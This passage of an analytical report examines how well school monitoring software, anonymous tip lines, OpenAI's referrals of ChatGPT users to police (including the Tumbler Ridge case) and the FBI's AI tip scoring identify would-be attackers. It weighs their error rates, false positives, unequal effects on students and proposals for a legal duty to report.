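However, the records may be biased in the same way as the referrals, because school staff decided which incidents to record as attacks. Suppose schools assess 1,000 Black students and 1,000 white students, and 140 in each group get into a scuffle that meets the definition of an attack. If schools record 123 of those Black students and 100 of those white students as attackers, the odds ratio is 1.26, even though the two groups behaved identically.

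Disability could affect the records differently. Students with special education plans may have more adults around them, who would see and stop more scuffles, and a stopped attempt still counts as an attack. Schools also expelled these students less often, so they had more time at school when they could get into a fight. Serious injuries would be a better measure, because schools are unlikely to overlook a broken bone whoever caused it, but the study recorded only 38.

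## Software that scans students' accounts

Most threat assessments begin when a classmate, parent or teacher reports something. Software that scans students' writing is another source of reports, and it covers almost every student. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* cites a survey in which nearly 90% of teachers said their school had used technology to track students' activity on devices in 2021–22.

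Earlier products read only what students posted publicly. Social Sentinel, which the school safety company Navigate360 later bought, searched social media for words and phrases that might signal a threat. *Social Media Surveillance in Schools* (Burke and Bloss, 2020) found no evidence to support vendors' and schools' claims about such scanners. During the pandemic, nearly every child received a school laptop or tablet, and demand grew for software that also reads students' private writing.

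### How the software works

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell this software and compared the descriptions on their websites. A district typically gives the company access to students' school accounts, installs a program on school devices, or does both. The software scans what students do online and sends staff an alert with the student's name and the content that set it off. Twelve of the 14 companies monitor students at any hour and in any place.

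| | Gaggle | Lightspeed Alert | GoGuardian Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | School accounts | Program on school devices, links to other software | Program on school devices, school accounts |
| What it reads | Google and Microsoft accounts, the Canvas learning platform, web browsing | Google and Microsoft accounts, web browsing, social media | Google and Microsoft accounts, web browsing |
| First review | AI | AI | Automated, method not stated |
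| Human reviewers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After hours | Alerts chosen staff, contacts police "as needed" | Alerts chosen staff | Alerts chosen staff |

The table differs from the study in one entry. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes what Gaggle's reviewers do. Vendors' websites are advertisements, so other entries could also be wrong.

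Gaggle scans what students search for or write on a school laptop, or on their own device when they log in to a school account. An algorithm picks out possible signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence and sends a screenshot to a Gaggle employee. If the employee thinks the possible threat might be serious, the company alerts the school. When the danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, often late at night. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student at home.

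In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle searched for words including "suicide", "self-harm", "bomb" and "gun", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). Matching words alone cannot distinguish a bomb threat from a history essay that mentions a bomb. A classifier or a human reviewer may be able to, but a reviewer who sees only a screenshot cannot ask the student what a joke meant.

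Some software also captures text that a student never sends. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student at Marana High School in Arizona who, while drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade, typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade. He read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. Within an hour the principal phoned her. The school suspended him, although he had a clean disciplinary record, and his family's lawsuit is now before a state trial court. Studies of leakage count what attackers told other people, so they don't measure how well a deleted draft indicates danger.

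### The records from Lawrence and Vancouver

The Lawrence district received more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months, and its officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025). Homework set off more than 200 of these false alarms. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school called students in a photography class to the principal's office over a false alarm about nudity. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such mistakes.

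The two-thirds figure is the share of alerts that officials decided were non-issues. It is not the share that were false positives for shootings, because officials were judging whether an alert deserved attention, not whether an attack would have followed. An alert that brings help to a suicidal student is a success for the software but a false positive as a prediction of a school attack. If nobody in Lawrence was planning an attack, all 1,200 alerts were false positives for shootings, even though officials dismissed only two-thirds of them. The figure is also not a false positive rate in the statistical sense, because it leaves out the students who never set off an alert.

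Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment, in the year to October 2024. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one student in four. By comparison, Florida's schools carried out a threat assessment on about one student in 110.

Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents in Vancouver for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. A flag for violence does not always concern an attack. One student, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal because of a short story with a mildly violent scene. Other false alarms included a silly chat between friends. In Owasso, Oklahoma, 281 of the district's nearly 1,000 alerts in 2023–24 concerned suicide and 168 concerned harassment. These published figures do not show how many alerts, if any, involved a planned attack.

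If software flags a tenth of all students, an alert is weak evidence that a student is an attacker. Even if every attacker were flagged, the alert's likelihood ratio could not be much above 10. In the imaginary country with 10 attackers among 50 million students, 5 million students would be flagged, and one in 500,000 of them would be an attacker. Alerts about explicit threats would be rarer and therefore more informative, but schools would need to record them separately to measure how much more informative they are.

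The software will also miss some attackers. It cannot read what students write on their own phones and private accounts unless the product covers those devices and accounts. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that students find ways around Gaggle once they know it is flagging them. Most known leakage happened in person, although many of the attacks involved took place before students had school accounts.

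Vendors hold most of the data on errors and do not publish it. The Lawrence figures became public because the district had recorded its verdicts and the Associated Press requested them. According to an essay in Time, researchers have not measured how many suicidal students these programs miss or documented what happens to students after an alert. Laboratory tests of text classifiers cannot provide this information, because they use different writers and different outcomes. A district could collect some of it by recording the reason for each alert, what staff did about it and what happened to the student over the following year.

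### When an alert reaches the police

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied in a chat linked to her school email: "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, Lesley Mathis, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Her parents sued the school system.

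Tennessee passed a law in 2023 that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under CSTAG, a team would have started by interviewing the girl and her friends, who could have explained the exchange in a few minutes. A duty to report immediately can bring in the police before anyone has asked the students what they meant. It also makes each false positive more harmful, so software needs to be much more accurate in a state with such a law than in one where a counsellor sees the alert first.

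Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". His criticism is reasonable, but police involvement extends beyond that school. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, found that 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contacting students. Among teachers whose schools monitored students outside school hours, 37% said after-hours alerts went directly to the police. These are shares of teachers, not of students or alerts, so they show that the practice is widespread but not how often it happens. In a later survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), fewer students and teachers reported cases going to the police.

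In Florida, alerts have also led to involuntary psychiatric examinations. The school safety programme in Polk County, a district of more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. About one in seven led to a case under the Baker Act, a state law that allows the authorities to require an evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of the students in these 72 cases may have been in real danger, so the cases can't all be counted as errors. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says that many children remember the experience as traumatic, so a mistaken examination does far more harm than an unnecessary talk with a counsellor.

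Polk County had little more than one alert per 1,000 students a year, while Vancouver's alerts involved about 100 in every 1,000 students. Differences between the students can't explain so large a gap. Polk's safety programme probably received only the most serious alerts, so comparing how the two districts responded would be misleading without knowing which alerts each had already filtered out.

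Even students who never set off an alert may change their behaviour. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after learning about Gaggle. A student who avoids looking up suicide or abuse for the same reason loses a source of help and doesn't produce the evidence the software was supposed to find.

### Unequal effects

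The best-documented unequal harm is to LGBTQ students. Flagged writing in Vancouver may have revealed the sexuality or gender identity of at least six students to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, and the board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023. In the 2022 survey, 13% of students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The share who were themselves outed could be much smaller, because dozens of students may know the same outed student.

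The evidence on disability comes mainly from surveys. LAist reports that students with disabilities, like LGBTQ students, are more likely than others to say that monitoring led to discipline. Some got into trouble for what the software found and others for how they reacted to being flagged. Schools already discipline students with disabilities more often than others, so monitoring may reproduce that disparity even if the software flags these students no less accurately.

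Nobody has published a good measurement of the software's error rates by race. O'Daffer and colleagues warn that AI may wrongly flag Black students more often, citing Hofmann and colleagues' research on dialect, but they studied websites, not alerts. EFF, a digital rights group, says the software often disproportionately targets minority students. The spurious flags it cites are foolish mistakes, but they don't show how often the software wrongly flags students in each group. A district that knew the race of every flagged student could compare the share of alerts it dismissed as non-issues for each group, although its staff might judge some students more harshly.

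*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* reports that Bark, a rival product, scans text in both English and Spanish. Without error rates for each language, outsiders cannot tell whether it makes more errors with Spanish-speaking students than with English-speaking students.

Students from poorer families may face more false alarms even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, because a school laptop may be the only computer they have. Suppose a program wrongly flags one message in 10,000. A student who writes 20,000 messages a year, all on a school laptop, would set off two false alarms a year. A student who writes only 2,000 of them on the laptop, and the rest on a phone that the school cannot read, would set off one every five years.

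### Evidence of benefit

Schools and vendors defend the software mainly as a way to find students in crisis. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Counsellors in Vancouver say families often do not know their child is struggling, and that even a false alarm gives counsellors a chance to meet a student. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a trafficking victim wrote messages knowing staff would read them through Gaggle. Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored to letting them loose on a playground without fences or supervisors.

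Some of these students probably received help they would not otherwise have had, but the vendors' totals are harder to believe. Herold (2021), in *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*, reports Gaggle's claim to have saved 1,408 lives in a year. At the national rate, roughly 250 to 300 of the 6 million students Gaggle now covers would be expected to die by suicide in a year. If the claim were literally true, then without Gaggle these students would have died by suicide at several times the national rate. The figure makes more sense as a count of students who seemed to be in serious danger, most of whom would have survived anyway.

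Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. RAND concluded in 2023 that there was only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. EFF cites the RAND study as evidence that the software may do more harm than good. K-12 Dive's summary, which describes a potentially useful tool with serious unanswered questions about accuracy and privacy, is closer to RAND's conclusion.

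Vancouver is paying $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, or about $5 per student a year. The same money would employ about one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, points out that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. A large district could test the software by introducing it in randomly chosen schools first and comparing rates of hospital treatment for self-harm with those at its other schools. Shootings are far too rare for any district to test the software's effect on them this way.

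### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in federal court in August 2025. They argue that the district searches every student's files without suspicion of wrongdoing, violating students' rights to free speech and privacy. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025), they also say that Gaggle removed students' artwork and often intercepted requests for help before they reached a teacher or counsellor. They want damages and a permanent ban on the district's use of Gaggle.

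The Lawrence Journal-World reports in *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* that the district denies violating the First Amendment and says the flagged material was not protected speech. The district agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from the monitoring, but the plaintiffs say it never did.

While the case was under way, the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote. Student journalists asked for records of the change, and the district tried to charge them almost $13,000, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). A federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and in July 2026 ordered it to pay the students' legal costs. That ruling concerns public records, not whether the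 monitoring is lawful. A jury trial is due in January 2027, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

### Anonymous tip lines

A tip line lets students report a worrying remark anonymously and doesn't require reading everyone else's messages. The person reporting often knows who made the remark and what led up to it, information a keyword filter lacks. Tips can also cover what students say in person. RAND found that reports from the public stopped about two-thirds of foiled attacks, which suggests that such tips are valuable, although the figure isn't limited to anonymous ones.

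The largest relevant study examined the Say Something Anonymous Reporting System, which the non-profit Sandy Hook Promise runs. It covered 103 school districts and 156 charter schools in one southeastern state from 2019 to 2023. *Securing schools, protecting minds* (Stilwell, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system led to 1,039 confirmed mental health interventions, averted 38 acts of school violence and prevented six planned school attacks.

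These figures are more relevant to school attacks than anything the vendors of scanning software have published, but they do not prove that the tip line reduced violence. The study used past administrative records and had no comparison group of schools without the tip line. Someone might have reported the same students to a teacher if the tip line had not existed, and some of the six plans might never have led to an attack. A count of successes also leaves out harmless students who were wrongly accused in a tip and attackers whom nobody reported.

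Tip lines can produce false positives in other ways. A student can use one to get a rival into trouble, and if the tip is anonymous, the team may be unable to ask the sender what they heard. If students find some classmates more threatening because of their race or disability, their tips will reflect that bias. Training students to report specific words and actions would help, as would interviewing the accused student before calling the police, unless the danger is immediate.

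Both systems also collect sensitive files about children, most of whom will never hurt anyone. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents that included names and weren't password-protected. In March 2026, after a possible breach of an anonymous tip app, David Riedman told Education Week (2026) that students who had reported others could become targets of violence if their identities became public. They could also face lawsuits from the families of students they had reported.

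## AI companies' reports to police and automated sorting of tips

Chatbot companies scan the conversations of far more people than a school's monitoring software does, and they decide for themselves when to tell the police. In February 2026 the public learned that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned a user eight months before she carried out one of Canada's worst mass shootings.

### The Tumbler Ridge attack

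In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

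Police say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She was 18, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

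The software flagged the account in June 2025, but the people who read the flagged material decided not to refer it. That decision was the false negative, and more sensitive software would not have changed it. The second account may have been a separate failure of detection, but O'Leary's letter does not describe what the user wrote there.

The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is not imminent. But a rule that requires imminence will miss attackers who make threats or leak their plans long before they act. One of the German school attackers described earlier first did so nearly six years before the attack. The ban also stopped OpenAI from seeing any later messages the user would have written on that account, and without a referral the police did not learn what the reviewers had seen. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the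 attack, because that would have depended on how the police responded.

#### A lower threshold

OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote. Reviewers can now refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary told the minister that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

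That tests the new criteria on one case whose outcome everyone already knew, so it cannot show how many harmless people they would also catch. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 flagged accounts, five of which belong to future attackers. A strict rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date refers 100 accounts and catches two of the five. A looser rule refers 2,000 accounts and catches four. The strict rule produces 49 false positives for each attacker it catches, while the looser rule adds 1,898 false positives to catch two more, or about 950 for each additional attacker.

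The numbers are invented, but loosening a rule usually has this effect, because the accounts a looser rule adds look more like harmless ones. To measure the actual effect, OpenAI could have reviewers who do not know which account was Van Rootselaar's apply the new criteria to every account the company banned for violence in June 2025, and count how many they would refer.

### How a conversation reaches the police

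According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. Trained employees then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.

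A small share of cases gets a longer investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company still uses the word "imminent" after changing its criteria, but its post does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how close an attack must seem before OpenAI notifies the police.

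These reviewers have much more context than a keyword filter. But unlike a CSTAG team, they cannot interview the user or anyone who knows the user, and they cannot easily find out whether the user owns a gun. The first person to question the user is likely to be a police officer. Users can appeal against a ban, but by the time they win, the police may already have visited them.

OpenAI also has milder responses. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's receive an alert if the company deactivates the child's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and that it might pause the account if this happens several times. Pausing an innocent user's account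 does far less harm than a police visit, so a lower threshold is reasonable.

ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Because this rule applies to everyone, the company does not have to predict anything about the user. Historians, journalists and others with innocent reasons to ask will have to look elsewhere.

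### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each referral concerned a different person, the company referred about one user in 6 million during the quarter.

Such a low rate guarantees high specificity. Even if all 200 people were harmless, OpenAI would still have avoided reporting about 99.99998% of its harmless users. But picking 200 users at random would have achieved the same specificity, so the figure is no evidence that the company picked the right people. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the people it reported were dangerous and how many dangerous users it missed.

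OpenAI has released almost none of this information. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement omits the countries and agencies that received the referrals, the number that led to arrests or charges, and figures for any earlier quarter. The announcement also does not separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give an error rate or the number of flags that reviewers read and dismissed.

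OpenAI publishes more precise counts of other contacts with the authorities. The first four rows of the table come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| What OpenAI counted | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of child sexual exploitation | January–June | 126,597 |
| Government requests for data other than content | January–June | 620 |
| Government requests for content | January–June | 146 |
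| Emergency requests from governments | January–June | 28 |
| Referrals to law enforcement (Rijo) | July–September | Over 200 |

OpenAI reported child exploitation about 300 times as often as it made the referrals it announced in October. Part of the difference is that American law requires companies to report child exploitation. These cases are also usually easier to judge, because possessing or sharing an abusive image is itself a crime, while a violent conversation is only evidence about what someone might do later.

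OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and an update every six months. The report will describe how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

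Two further counts would make the report much more useful. Police forces could tell OpenAI how many referrals they judged groundless, which would give a rough idea of the number of false positives. After each mass shooting, the company could also check whether the attacker had an account and how its systems and reviewers had assessed it. It did this after Tumbler Ridge, and if it did so every time, it could begin to measure its false negatives.

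### Two referred cases

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news stories. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

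His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Anyone judging the conversation needs the replies too, because they might show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, that the chatbot had asked leading questions, or that he had asked for practical help and kept pressing for it.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the plan was real, but if it was not, an innocent man spent nearly eight weeks in custody and lost contact with his son. Because he was detained, the absence of an attack during those weeks does not show whether the plan was real. Counting back 54 days from his release puts his arrest around 20 June, so his referral was not among those that OpenAI counted from July.

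The other story is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Stalking someone online or sending written threats is a crime whether or not violence follows. A conviction would show that the referral led police to a real offence, but not that the person was going to attack anyone. OpenAI also chose both examples, and a company illustrating its success is unlikely to choose a referral that sent police to someone harmless.

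Neither story describes a plan for a mass shooting at a school or in a crowd. The police should try to stop a parent from killing their child, but a referral that prevents such a killing is not evidence that the company can identify mass shooters.

### Google's report and the FBI's claim

Other technology companies report threats too. According to the Justice Department, Google told the FBI on 31 August 2025 about YouTube comments that allegedly threatened an attack on a Black preschool in North Carolina. WORLD's *Would-be school shooter arrested in North Carolina, FBI says* reports that local officers arrested a 25-year-old man and charged him with communicating a threat of mass violence on educational property. After he was released on a $30,000 bond, the FBI arrested him again on federal charges.

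This is probably the case that FBI director Kash Patel cited in May 2026 to promote the bureau's use of AI. In a Fox News op-ed, he wrote that its system for handling tips had helped "stop an attacker plotting a mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool". He did not name the suspect, but the place, the target and the FBI office that handled the tip all match.

If it is the same case, Google found the threat and reported it, and the FBI's software at most moved the report up the queue. An explicit threat to shoot small children would probably have alarmed whoever read it first. The state charge was for making a threat, which is easier to prove than a plot. On a podcast, Patel went further, saying the FBI had "stopped a school massacre" after sorting the tip with AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026). He also credited cooperation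 with technology companies for preventing a school shooting in New York.

The op-ed gives no count of school threats that AI helped to detect. Its figures of 6,300 missing children found and 2,000 child abusers arrested in a year are for other work, and Patel attributes the increases only "largely" to the new technology. *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (Casiano, 2026) gives a more recent figure of over 140 "AI use cases". This is a count of the ways the bureau uses AI, whether or not they work.

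### How the FBI scores tips

The FBI received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024), or about 1.6 million a year. Its software scores each one. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* quotes a government inventory that defines the score as the probability that a tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it contains a threat to life or staff refer it to another agency.

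The score therefore largely predicts whether FBI staff will take the tip seriously, much as the Cincinnati classifier predicted clinicians' ratings. It is not the probability of an attack. The inventory describes the training data only as "agency generated". If those data record how staff handled past tips, and staff were too quick to pursue tips about some groups, the software would learn to put similar tips first. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, raised the same concern with FedScoop.

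The harm from a wrong score depends on where the software is used in the process. The Justice Department describes a queue in which human reviewers see the highest-scoring tips first. A low score then only delays a tip, although a delay could be fatal if the attack is planned for the same day. Scores matter more for social media posts, because staff see only those above a threshold, so nobody reads a threatening post that is wrongly scored below it (a false negative).

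In 2024 Cynthia Kaiser, an FBI cyber official, described a safer arrangement in which the software rechecks tips after a person has reviewed them. The software can then flag a tip that the person wrongly dismissed. It creates new false negatives only if reviewers become careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

In a September 2019 email that FedScoop obtained, an FBI IT specialist discussed two tips that the new process would have closed and warned colleagues not to "expect the algorithm will catch everything". The FBI blacked out a section headed "scores" in the records it released, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained error rates. The email also contradicts Kash Patel's claim that AI had "almost zero role" at the bureau until he arrived in 2025, since the algorithms were already running on FBI servers.

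According to Patel, the tool now transcribes each call, drafts a summary and compares it with other open threats, as well as scoring it. The software scored calls from a synopsis, according to the 2023 version of the inventory. If it still does, an error in transcribing a caller with a strong accent could pass into the summary and then into the score. The examiner would have to listen to the recording to notice the error.

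Outside scrutiny has not kept up with this expansion. The FBI listed 19 uses of AI in 2024 and 50 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. In January 2026, none of the high-impact systems the FBI had deployed had completed the government's required risk management steps.

### Who is likely to be reported by mistake

OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for many harmless reasons, including fiction, history and politics. Some of these users are more likely than others to be reported to police by mistake. A novelist who spends months planning a fictional massacre would produce the kind of pattern across conversations that the company now looks for. So might someone who is frightened by their own violent thoughts and keeps returning to talk about them. Human reviewers should clear most of the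 novelists, but the second group is harder to clear because reviewers would also expect some attackers to sincerely confess violent thoughts.

The dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found in older language models could also cause errors in software that reads chats, and translation can change the meaning of a threat or a joke. Kash Patel says the FBI's translation models are roughly 80% accurate and that linguists can concentrate on the rest, but they first have to find out which translations are wrong. His figure is for evidence in general, and the error rate for threats could be higher or lower.

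The consequences of a report also depend on the country. OpenAI has users worldwide, and the same conversation could lead to a short talk with an officer in one country and weeks in a cell in another. If a company applied one threshold everywhere, the harm to people it wrongly referred would therefore vary widely. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and criteria that account for the Canadian context, which might help there.

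### Whether companies should have a duty to report

OpenAI had no legal duty to report the Tumbler Ridge account in Canada and would have had none in the United States, according to Van Dort. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services to give customers' messages to the government. It allows but does not require them to do so when they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires large platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

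Van Dort wants the United States to adopt a reporting duty modelled on its child protection law, which requires companies that learn of child exploitation material to report it to a national tip line. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 if they do not. Under her proposal, AI companies would send a similar tip line the conversations that their software flagged as serious threats. Independent experts would then decide whether to involve the police.

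The proposed expert body would have advantages over the current system, in which a private company makes these decisions under rules it writes and can change. The company has commercial reasons both to protect its users' privacy and to avoid blame for a massacre. A single body would apply one standard to every company. It could also notice when the same person had alarmed several of them, and keep the records of outcomes that OpenAI has not published.

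However, a duty to report only clear and imminent threats would probably not have changed what happened in Tumbler Ridge, since OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan. Van Dort concedes that such a law might not resolve cases like this one. A duty to pass on everything the software flags as serious would be more likely to help, but an outside body would then receive the private conversations of many people whom a company's own reviewers would have cleared. The experts would also face the same uncertainty as OpenAI's staff and be no more able to interview the user.

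A company that can be fined for failing to report a threat, but not for reporting a harmless person, has a strong incentive to report whenever it is unsure. Tennessee's reporting law for schools, and the arrest of the 13-year-old girl there, show what can follow. Van Dort also cites OpenAI's own concern about officers turning up to investigate people who may have broken no law, and warns that a startled person could react in a way that escalates into serious harm.

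The child protection law requires companies to report abuse they find but not to look for it. A violence law written the same way would also give a company that wanted to avoid fines and difficult decisions a reason to scan less.

A duty to report might also discourage people from seeking help. Someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts may get the number of a crisis line or a suggestion to see a doctor, and OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to calm such situations. If that person expects to be reported to the police, they may tell nobody. Peterson and her co-authors made a similar argument against punishing people for leakage. A careful attacker could switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where no company sees the conversation.

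The present system can also discourage people from seeking help, since OpenAI already makes referrals and says so publicly. A legal duty would worsen the problem mainly if it led to many more reports, or if people came to believe that any mention of violence would lead to a police visit. Sending uncertain cases to mental health workers first would reduce that fear. It would also make mistakes less harmful, provided the workers did not pass every name on to the police.
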